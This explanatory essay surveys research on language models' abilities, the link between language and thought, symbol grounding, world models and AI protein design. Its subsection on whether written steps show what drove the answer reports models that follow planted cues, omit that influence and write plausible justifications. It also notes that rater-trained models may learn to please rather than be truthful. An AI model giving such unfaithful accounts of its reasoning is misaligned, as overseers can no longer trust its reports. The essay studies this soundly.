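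A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it would get half the questions right, provided that no other demand is higher. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. But its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so anyone judging by a single general score would expect it to succeed.

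The 15 models in the study, the most capable of which was OpenAI's o1, had different strengths and weaknesses. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better at logic, mathematics and working out what other people think, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these. Benchmarks often tested several abilities at once. For example, civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable levels of most of the other abilities the study measured.

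The researchers then used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% on kinds of task the predictor hadn't seen and 75% on whole benchmarks it hadn't seen. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks, but that matches the study's figure for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks.

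Performance on some text tasks helps predict performance on others, especially when we know what the new task demands. The study doesn't show whether this holds for images or sound, because all its tasks were text, including those on its spatial reasoning scale.

### What text tests leave out

The correlation between a text test and a vision test depends on how closely each one tracks the general factor ($\lambda$ in the previous section). Text benchmarks can measure this only for the text test. The vision test's $\lambda$ could be 0.9 or 0.1 without changing any text result. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their data included no tests of visual processing, short-term memory or speed.

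The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 scales, points out that factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks, just as it can't detect one that every person has. If no model in a sample can remember anything between sessions, lasting memory won't show up as a factor, however much a system needs it.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, included tasks with images. They found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models text and image versions of three psychological tests: Raven's matrices, a card-sorting test with an unstated rule, and a search for tokens hidden in boxes. The models' overall scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. The overall scores included the text versions,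 so this correlation is only limited evidence that general ability extends beyond text.

Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices alone had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but 0.87 with scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Both figures are very uncertain because the first comes from at most ten models and the second from six. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result is a reason to test visual reasoning separately, but it doesn't show that text skill is useless for predicting it.

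Even a perfect correlation between scores on text tasks and video games would show only that models rank in the same order on both. The correlation could be 1 even if every model scored below 10% on the games. A model can therefore rank high on text tests and still do poorly on games. A later section describes a model that solved an open conjecture but scored 7.8% on simple games.

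## Is language the medium of thought, in people and in models?

Some people who have lost nearly all their language can still do mathematics and find the rule behind a list of numbers, so adult human thought doesn't seem to need language. A network that learns from what people have written may learn much more than the brain's language areas do, so this evidence doesn't show, as some critics conclude, that a language model can't think. Models often reason better when they write out their steps, but those steps are an incomplete record of what produced the answer.

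### People who reason without language

If people think in language, people who lose language should also lose some kinds of thinking, and the brain's language areas should be active during those kinds of thinking. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that neither happens.

Their first evidence comes from aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia, who have trouble with both words and grammar, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome have some degree of intellectual disability, yet their language is close to typical.

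The second body of evidence comes from brain scans. Fedorenko and others have mapped a "language network", areas usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to speech, writing and signing. To find it in a volunteer, they look for areas that are more active while the person reads sentences than while they read lists of made-up words. These areas barely respond when people do arithmetic, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs. Fedorenko calls the network "a glorified parser" and places thinking elsewhere in the brain (McGovern Institute, 2025).

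This evidence had not covered logic, where a link with language seems most plausible. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned healthy adults' brains during three tasks, each with a harder and an easier version. In the first, volunteers either worked out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another or applied a rule they had been given. The second used syllogisms. In one example, both versions start from the premise that if the block is large, it isn't yellow. The easier one adds that the block is large, so it isn't yellow, and the harder one adds that the block is yellow, so it isn't large. The two take about equally long to read, so any extra brain activity in the harder version should come from the deduction. In the third task, volunteers picked the odd one out among geometric patterns.

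| Comparison | Estimated change in the language network's signal | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against made-up words | +1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule against applying one | +0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard against easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard against easy patterns | +0.15 | 0.12 |

Comparing hard and easy problems would miss any reasoning that the language network did equally in both. But the network responded to the syllogisms about as strongly as to ordinary sentences of similar length, which suggests that it was only involved in reading them. Finding rules and judging patterns instead engaged the "multiple demand network", a set of areas active in many kinds of difficult task. The extra deduction in the hard syllogisms raised activity in a third set of areas, but not in either of these networks.

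Kean and colleagues also tested two people with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S., who performed at or near chance on tests of grammar. They had trouble telling who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, similar to the results of people without aphasia. They solved 25 and 26 of 30 pattern puzzles, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

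A study of larger groups of patients, however, suggests that reasoning depends at least partly on language. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, 70% of patients completed at least two of the six categories in a card-sorting test with unstated rules, but nobody with severe language impairment did. Kean and colleagues reply to such findings that a stroke often damages areas near the language network as well. Two people who reason well despite severe language loss are therefore better evidence than many who have both impairments, although two is a small number. The card-sorting researchers agree that reasoning is independent of grammar. Their patients who failed had trouble with comprehension and word meanings, so the remaining disagreement is about whether reasoning depends on those.

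Language may still play a role in learning to think. Fedorenko and colleagues discuss deaf children who spend years with little or no access to language. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, but some of their reasoning develops late. Adults may also use words to keep track of intermediate results. Kean and colleagues accept that people can offload such results into words, digits or diagrams, which is different from thinking in them.

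### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2023) applied this division to AI. It distinguishes formal linguistic competence, getting the form of language right, from functional linguistic competence, using language to do things in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional competence draws on logic, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people.

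"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" warns against assuming that a fluent system must think well, or that a system that thinks badly must be a poor model of language. The models of the time were fluent but thought unevenly. One model that learned from roughly as many words as a child might hear scored 86% on a grammar test, close to the human score of 89%. GPT-3, a much larger model, could add two-digit numbers but did poorly with three-digit numbers.

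Mahowald and colleagues concluded that training future models to predict the next word would produce formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. They also concluded that a model that mastered both would probably need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for each, which engineers could build in or which might emerge during training. They did not claim that language models could not acquire functional competence.

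The first conclusion has held up fairly well. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began as a fluent next-token predictor and became good at competition mathematics only after training that rewarded correct answers. But that training made the same network much better at reasoning, with no logic engine attached, so Mahowald and colleagues' suggestion that progress might require combining language models with separate reasoning systems now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics.

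Whether separate mechanisms emerge inside a single network is something researchers can test. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave each neuron a score:

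$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{altered}}\right) \times g_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each version, and $g_i$ is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activity. A neuron scores high if it reacts to the change and the answer depends on its reaction.

For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Two random sets of that size would share about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains overlap far more than chance would predict. When the researchers disrupted one task's top neurons, accuracy on other tasks fell by 25.9 percentage points within the same domain and by 2.5 across domains. Disrupting language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks but by less than half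 a point elsewhere. In GPT-2, an early model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but these weren't separate from each other.

Han and colleagues are broadly right to conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's. However, they group syllogisms with arithmetic under the multiple demand network, and Kean and colleagues found that harder deduction doesn't make that network more active in people. If the models do handle syllogisms and arithmetic together, they may differ from the brain in that respect. The six models were also ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models, and each task required only the next token.

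Other studies found a less clear division. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared the mechanisms behind ten tasks in five models. Formal (grammar-like) tasks shared little machinery with functional (reasoning-like) ones, but they also shared little with each other, so there was no single language system. However, the mechanism for one formal task could do other formal tasks better than functional ones. The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference from Han and colleagues' results, since five of their eight language tasks test grammatical agreement, and similar tasks should share neurons.

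*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models represent sums and sentences in separate regions, but represent mathematical word problems in the language region at every layer. This may only mean that word problems look like prose, because where a model represents a problem doesn't show how the model solves it.

### Does a model of language have to be thoughtless?

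Benjamin Riley's essay *Large Language Mistake* (2025), published in The Verge, makes the best-known argument about AI based on this neuroscience. Riley argues that language models only model language, that human thinking is largely independent of language, and that better models of language are therefore unlikely to match human intelligence. Riley writes that people who lose their language can still reason and fall in love, but that taking language away from a language model leaves "literally nothing at all."

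The evidence on people supports the claim about human thinking, but the claim that language models model only language is weaker. Language models are named for their training data, and predicting text well can take much more than grammar. In an example from Han and colleagues, predicting a word near the end of a detective novel may require narrowing down the suspects, guessing at motives and working out whether a bullet could have come through the window.

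According to Mahowald and colleagues, the brain's language network doesn't seem to track structure beyond a single clause, whereas current models can take in several novels at once. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) compares the network to a language model inside the head, "a mindless language processor". The comparison helps explain the brain but is misleading about current models, because they can do arithmetic. A model that was only an artificial language network should be as useless at arithmetic as the brain's language network is.

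A blog reply, *The Larger Language Mistake*, points out that even if two systems are separate in the brain, the output of one can carry information about the other. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves write that language "reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought. Chess players don't think in chess notation, but a program that could reliably predict grandmasters' written moves would play very good chess.

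Han and colleagues' experiment also comes close to what Riley imagined. When they disrupted the neurons that mattered most for language tasks, the models made errors of grammar and word form but mostly kept their ability to reason. Disrupting the neurons for physical reasoning led the models to write well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model contains nothing besides language, though the experiment isn't a full counterpart to aphasia, because the disruption covered only a tiny share of each network and the models still had to read the question.

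Riley concedes that AI might reach intelligence by a route unlike ours, but sees no obvious reason to expect intelligence from text, because people know things that are hard to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. This is a separate argument about what text leaves out, and it would be just as strong if people did think in language. The next section discusses it.

The neuroscientist Kean told PsyPost that the brain's division of labour may help explain both the successes and the characteristic failures of reasoning in language models (*Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*).

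In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Riley's. The only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. Rothschild attributes this to compression. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Language leaves out most of the detail and keeps the facts people care about, which makes it feasible to infer what comes next.

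This is a good explanation of why text was the place to start, but models may reason well because of what the text contains rather than because language is a good format for thinking. People have recorded their arguments, proofs and explanations in text, and video has no comparable archive. Rothschild leaves open how far language shapes human thought, so the argument can be right about models without contradicting the evidence from aphasia.

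### Do the written steps show what drove the answer?

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought in words, so it appears to think in language. Researchers call a chain faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. They can't easily observe that process, so they usually test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two early experiments that gave reasons to doubt that models rely on the reasoning they write. Turpin and colleagues put superficial cues in the prompt and found that models followed them, then wrote plausible reasons for the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and found that models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests they may not have been relying on that reasoning.

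Reasoning models describe what influenced their answers more often than non-reasoning models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice academic questions from MMLU and looked at cases where the cue influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. R1's chains of thought still left out the influence in about two cases out of five. Chua and Evans also found signs that reward models, which score answers during training, make responses less faithful.

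A model can mention some kinds of hints more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 445 logic puzzles with hints. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. One possible reason is that a harmful hint creates a conflict the model has to work through, while a helpful one agrees with its answer. In that case, the chain of thought would record the difficulties the model had more than the causes of its answer.

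*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful chains of thought even with ordinary prompts that contained no planted hints. Reasoning models produced them less often, but still produced some. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions that logically require different ones.

A model can need a chain to reach its answer even if the chain is unfaithful. In the earlier cup problem, the model uses each position it writes down to work out the next, so changing "cup 3" to "cup 4" halfway through should change the final answer. A multiple-choice question about history may need no such working, so the model can choose an answer before it writes anything and then produce a justification. Experiments with cues mostly test whether a chain reports every influence on the answer. They provide much less evidence about whether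 the model needed the chain, as it often does for long calculations.

### Reasoning without words

If the written steps matter because they store intermediate results, they don't have to be words. GPT-6 Astra, for example, developed a symbolic shorthand, described in a later section. Other designs do part of the reasoning without text.

The best known is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Normally a model turns its final internal state into a token and then reads that token back in. In Coconut's "latent mode", it skips the token and feeds the state itself into the next step:

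$$h_k = f(h_{k-1}),$$

where $h_k$ is the vector that makes up the model's internal state after step $k$. The model then switches back to "language mode" to give its answer.

A state can hold far more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, though a model may use only a small fraction of them. A state could, for example, keep two possible next steps open at once, while writing a token commits the model to one. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this commitment allows precise computation but risks committing to a wrong step early. The precision makes sense because writing a token works like rounding. A state that means "almost certainly cup 3" becomes exactly "cup 3", so small errors don't carry over.

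Coconut starts with problems that have written solutions and trains the model in stages, each of which replaces one more written step with a latent one. The latent steps only have to help predict what follows, so they needn't encode the sentences they replace. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a successor, CODI, which trains a "student" to reason in internal states. At certain steps, the student learns to match the states of a "teacher" that writes out its reasoning. The study tested both methods on GPT-2 and on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. These are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about how well a leading model could reason without words.

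In both designs, the model learns to reason without words by training on examples written by people or other models. Language is then a way to acquire the skill, but it isn't needed for every step of using it. Something similar may be true of people, since the adults who were scanned and the patients with aphasia had language when they learned to reason.

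## Can a model trained on words know the world they describe?

Language models learn a great deal about the world from text, including which colours look alike and which streets meet, but their knowledge can have gaps that ordinary questions don't reveal. Some critics argue that a model trained only on text can't mean anything by its words, however good its answers are. That argument depends heavily on what "meaning" is, but experiments can show some of what a model knows.

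### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters to look up. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem, which is to explain how the symbols in a machine could mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who read them.

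Harnad's argument has three premises. First, an AI program built from symbols and rules has access only to the symbols, which it handles by their shape. Second, following the rules from one symbol leads only to other symbols. Third, a symbol has a meaning of its own only if something other than a human interpreter connects it to the thing it is about. If all three are true, the program's symbols have no meaning of their own.

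Harnad thought engineers could solve the problem by tying some symbols to perception. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that a system would need "iconic" representations, which preserve the form of what reaches the senses, and "categorical" ones, which keep only what distinguishes one kind of thing from another. A system that had grounded "horse" and "stripes" could then learn "zebra" from words alone. So on Harnad's view, text can teach most of a language if the learner already has a basic set of grounded words.

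*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models face the same difficulty, even though they work with vectors instead of symbols. The vectors reflect which tokens tend to occur near each other, and a list of numbers is no more obviously about horses than a Chinese character is. Harnad's more recent *Language writ large* holds that language models have no grounding in the senses or movement, and suggests that some of their apparent coherence comes from constraints built into human language.

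### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known version of this argument about language models. In its thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Its replies may sound right, but Bender and Koller say it doesn't know what any of them mean.

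The argument behind the story goes like this:

1. A language model is a system trained only to predict strings of text.
2. Those strings contain the form of language, meaning the words and their order, but not what the speakers were trying to communicate.
3. Meaning is the relation between form and what a speaker is trying to communicate.
4. Nothing can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.
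5. So a language model can't learn meaning.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because what people want to communicate affects what they write. If messages about rain are usually followed by messages about shelter, a good enough observer can learn something about why people mention rain. The observer might still not know that rain is wet, but it would know something about rain.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked about something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they tell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. This version is harder to refute, but it also means that the octopus's failure to grasp meaning doesn't affect anything it can do by telegraph.

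The first premise no longer describes the leading models either. Their developers also train them with rewards for correct answers and working programs, and many of the models learn from images. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that these models lack meaning.

### Meaning from relations and from other people

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts, and they reject the idea that words get their meaning only from the things they refer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't ground directly in perception. A model can learn from text how "prime number" relates to "divide", "factor" and "seven", and there may be little else to know. Piantadosi and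 Hill conclude that nobody can tell from a model's design or training data alone whether it has meanings, and that researchers have to look at how its internal states relate to one another.

Some of the relations between words that a model learns from text match relations in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, a model trained on text alone, a few colour names with their RGB codes, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. GPT-3 then did well at giving codes for other colours. It must have learned from text roughly how colours relate to one another.

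Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a matching structure is enough, because many sets of things can share the same structure. A diagram of ten dots and the distances between them could be a map of ten towns or a chart of how similar ten cheeses taste, and something outside the diagram has to determine which it is.

They find that link in testimony and in functions whose success depends on the facts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others whose use of it goes back to someone who had handled it. A language model can be part of this chain too. As for functions, certain neurons have the function of detecting edges, so it is an error when they fire and no edge is there. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, with truthfulness as one criterion, could similarly give it the function of stating facts correctly.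 A false answer would then misrepresent the world, rather than just being an unlikely string.

The uranium example is convincing. The argument about ratings is less so, because human raters reward whatever looks true to them, so a model might learn to please them rather than to say what is true. Training that runs the model's program and rewards the model only if the program works would avoid this problem, at least for code. The two philosophers claim only that a model's internal states can be about things in the world, and they leave open whether the model understands those things.

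They also deny that cameras or a body would solve the problem. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict these recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but it would have learned this from other people's recordings without touching a ball, much as a language model learns from other people's writing. If learning from second-hand data prevents a language model from grasping meaning, it prevents this network from doing so too.

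According to the 2026 survey, about half of the natural-language researchers polled in 2022 agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The disagreement is partly about definitions, so better models alone won't end it.

### Comparing concepts in people and models

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes asking instead whether models differ measurably from people, especially on concepts where one would expect the senses to matter. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) compared models with people on 4,442 English words. People had already rated the words on 18 scales, including how pleasant the thing is, how easy it is to picture, and how much they experience it through each of six senses and five parts of the body. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, which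 was trained on text, and GPT-4, which was also trained on images. The table shows how well the models' ratings correlated with the human averages.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How pleasant it is | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| How easy it is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
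| Experienced through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models did worse on the senses and movement, as the critics would expect. GPT-4 also improved most on the scales most closely related to sight in people. Across the 18 scales, its improvement correlated at 0.77 with how strongly each scale was related to the visual one. The pattern was weaker when Xu and colleagues used other scales as the reference point.

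This is suggestive, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI hadn't published. Some scales also had less room for improvement than others, since GPT-3.5 had already scored above 0.90 on pleasantness but very low on the visual scales. A clean test would train the same model with and without images.

The gap also looks smaller when GPT-4 is compared with individual people rather than with averages. GPT-4 agreed with individual raters at least about as well as they agreed with each other on sight, touch, taste, sensations inside the body, and movements of the hand and arm. It fell short on hearing, smell and the other body parts. GPT-4 had no sense of taste, so a model doesn't need a sense to give humanlike ratings of it. Similarly, people born blind can understand colour words much as sighted people do.

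Ratings also test what a model knows about human experience, which isn't the same as having the experience. Someone who has never kicked a football might still know that people experience one mainly through their feet. A model might also have the relevant knowledge but use the scale differently from the human raters. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the work of Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) still see such models as a powerful way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses.

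Newer models still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) gave 21 models the task from two psychology experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, and found a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground abstract concepts. This fits the earlier ratings, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people less closely on abstract words than on concrete ones. But the newer study also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models, so the models may represent these aspects of a concept without mentioning them as people do.

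### A board inside a network

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including after its own actions. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry such small-scale models in their heads and use them to try out actions before taking them. It is hard to test whether language models have anything similar using real text, because nobody can write down the whole world that the text describes, but it is easy to write down the complete state of a board game.

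In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over lines of the opponent's discs by trapping them. The network saw only the names of squares, such as "F5", and learned to predict the next one without being told the rules or that there was a board. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when the researchers removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data and tested it on games with that opening, so it hadn't just memorised games.

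To look for a representation of the board inside the transformer, the researchers trained probes, small separate networks that predict each square's state (black, white or empty) from the transformer's internal vectors. The probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% on an untrained transformer, so most of the information came from what the transformer had learned and not from the probe.

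This doesn't yet show that the transformer used the board, because information can be present in its internal vectors without affecting its predictions. To test this, the researchers edited the vectors until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the transformer continue. Its predictions switched to the moves that were legal on the edited board, even for positions that could never occur in a real game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the transformer represented squares as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Reading the board in these terms was much easier, requiring only a weighted sum of the vector's numbers.

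These experiments show that predicting text can make a network build a model of what produced the text, but not that it always will. A list of Othello moves determines the board, and 20 million random games cover a huge variety of positions, whereas ordinary writing leaves out most of the world.

### Good routes on a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' implicit world models were coherent. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Given a new pair of start and end points, the models almost always produced a valid route. Probes could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the models' vectors.

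The researchers then tested the models against two rules that a model with a correct map should follow. The same turns must be possible after any two routes that lead to the same intersection, and if two routes lead to different intersections, some later sequence of turns must be possible from only one of them. Models that had learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes often broke these rules. When the researchers drew the map implied by such a model's routes, it had streets in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed over other streets.

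When the model trained on shortest routes was forced to take an unexpected turn just 1% of the time, its share of valid trips fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A driver who knows a city can easily recover from a wrong turn, but the model often could not. The turn put it somewhere that efficient routes rarely go, where its map was wrong.

A model trained on random drives through the city did far better on these tests and coped much better with detours. The format was the same, so text itself wasn't the problem. Random drives include strange places and pointless turns, which reveal how the streets connect. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a model trained on random games had a much more coherent picture of the board than one trained on championship games. Experts avoid bad positions, so their games provide little information about such positions.

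The Othello and taxi studies are therefore compatible. Probes and edits can show that a model represents a situation and uses that representation. Coherence tests can show whether the representation is correct across situations, including ones rare in the training data. Both studies used small networks trained on a single kind of sequence, so they show what can happen but don't measure today's leading models. Still, general text could leave similar gaps in a model's representations, because people mostly write about what is unusual or worth knowing and leave out what readers take for granted.

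### Learning from observation

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and led fundamental AI research at Meta, thinks these gaps are too large for text to fill. He argued in a 2022 paper that AI systems need world models to reason, plan and act, and that they should learn these models by watching the world, as infants do.

LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A large language model trains on roughly $10^{14}$ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, so the child has received

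$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

through the eyes alone. Yet the child knows how objects fall, roll and break.

The calculation shows that young children get plenty of data, but it doesn't show that text has too little. Most of the bytes that reach the eye repeat what arrived a moment earlier, while text is already heavily condensed. Rothschild thought language was a good source to learn from for this reason. Children born blind get no visual data and still learn that dropped cups break, though they handle cups and a language model doesn't. LeCun's case is strongest for knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

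LeCun also thinks a system should predict events in outline, as people do. Someone who imagines a glass hitting the floor expects it to shatter but doesn't picture the path of every shard. In LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), software hides part of a video during training, and the network predicts an abstract summary of the hidden part instead of its pixels. The network can then ignore details that nobody could predict.

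LeCun left Meta in December 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised more than a billion dollars in 2026, according to a Chinese-language overview of the field (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). Results so far are modest. In 2025, Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from video how objects move, but there is no clear evidence that its summaries are rich enough for planning in an open environment. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing the video game *Minecraft*, practised inside its own predictions, and mined diamonds. Danijar Hafner, who led that work, trains the system to predict pixels and doubts that it needs as much compression as LeCun wants.

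Other researchers doubt that either approach will be enough. 蒋 reports that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks larger world models are unlikely to reproduce human understanding, which also includes layered ideas about causes and other minds. Melanie Mitchell worries that "world model" has become a name for whatever current AI lacks. LeCun himself regards a world model as only one essential part of an intelligent system.

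### Must a general agent have a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents need world models* (2025) that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent can push a sticky door, and we want to know what it has learned about the door. We ask it to push ten times, and to first press a red button if it is aiming for six openings or fewer, or a blue one if it is aiming for seven or more. It can't change how sticky the door is, so a competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If the door opens 70% of the time, six or fewer openings has a 35% chance, so the agent presses blue. If we change the red button to mean seven or fewer, the chance rises to 62%, so it presses red. We can infer from this switch that the door opens about 70% of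 the time, even though the agent never stated a probability.

The theorem generalises this to every action in every state. It assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can always see which one it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. It also assumes that for every goal made of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe its choices can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

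$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an agent that always does as well as possible ($\delta = 0$) and an outcome with a 50% chance, the error is at most 10 percentage points when $n$ is 51, and at most 1 point when $n$ is 5,001. When $n$ is 1, the formula sets no limit on the error, which fits the researchers' other result that an agent pursuing only immediate goals may need no world model.

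The theorem supports LeCun's claim that general agents need world models, but not the claim that text can't provide them. It applies regardless of how an agent got its model or how the model is stored, so a language model that handled enough goals well enough would have to contain one too. The assumptions are also demanding, since real environments are mostly hidden from view and no current system comes close to the best possible performance on every long goal. The taxi model trained on shortest routes fits the theorem, since its map was wrong and it failed when a trip required unusual turns.

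### Designing proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6.2 had designed minibinders, small proteins meant to bind to a chosen spot on a larger one. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein can bind to. Engineers usually design minibinders with specialised models trained on protein structures. The result seems hard to reconcile with the idea that language models know too little about the physical world.

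GPT-6.2 designed the shapes using only reasoning and general-purpose code. For one target, the model proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes that would allow that fit. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs and found evidence that 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 18 of the 35 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest of the five targets.

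However, specialised models did two important parts of the work. SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids that should fold into each shape, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 then selected which candidates were worth making. The 10.9% rate therefore measures GPT-6.2 and these models together. Isolating GPT-6.2's contribution would require giving the same specialised models shapes from a much simpler source and seeing how far the rate fell. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a rate of 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), though rates from different experiments are only roughly comparable.

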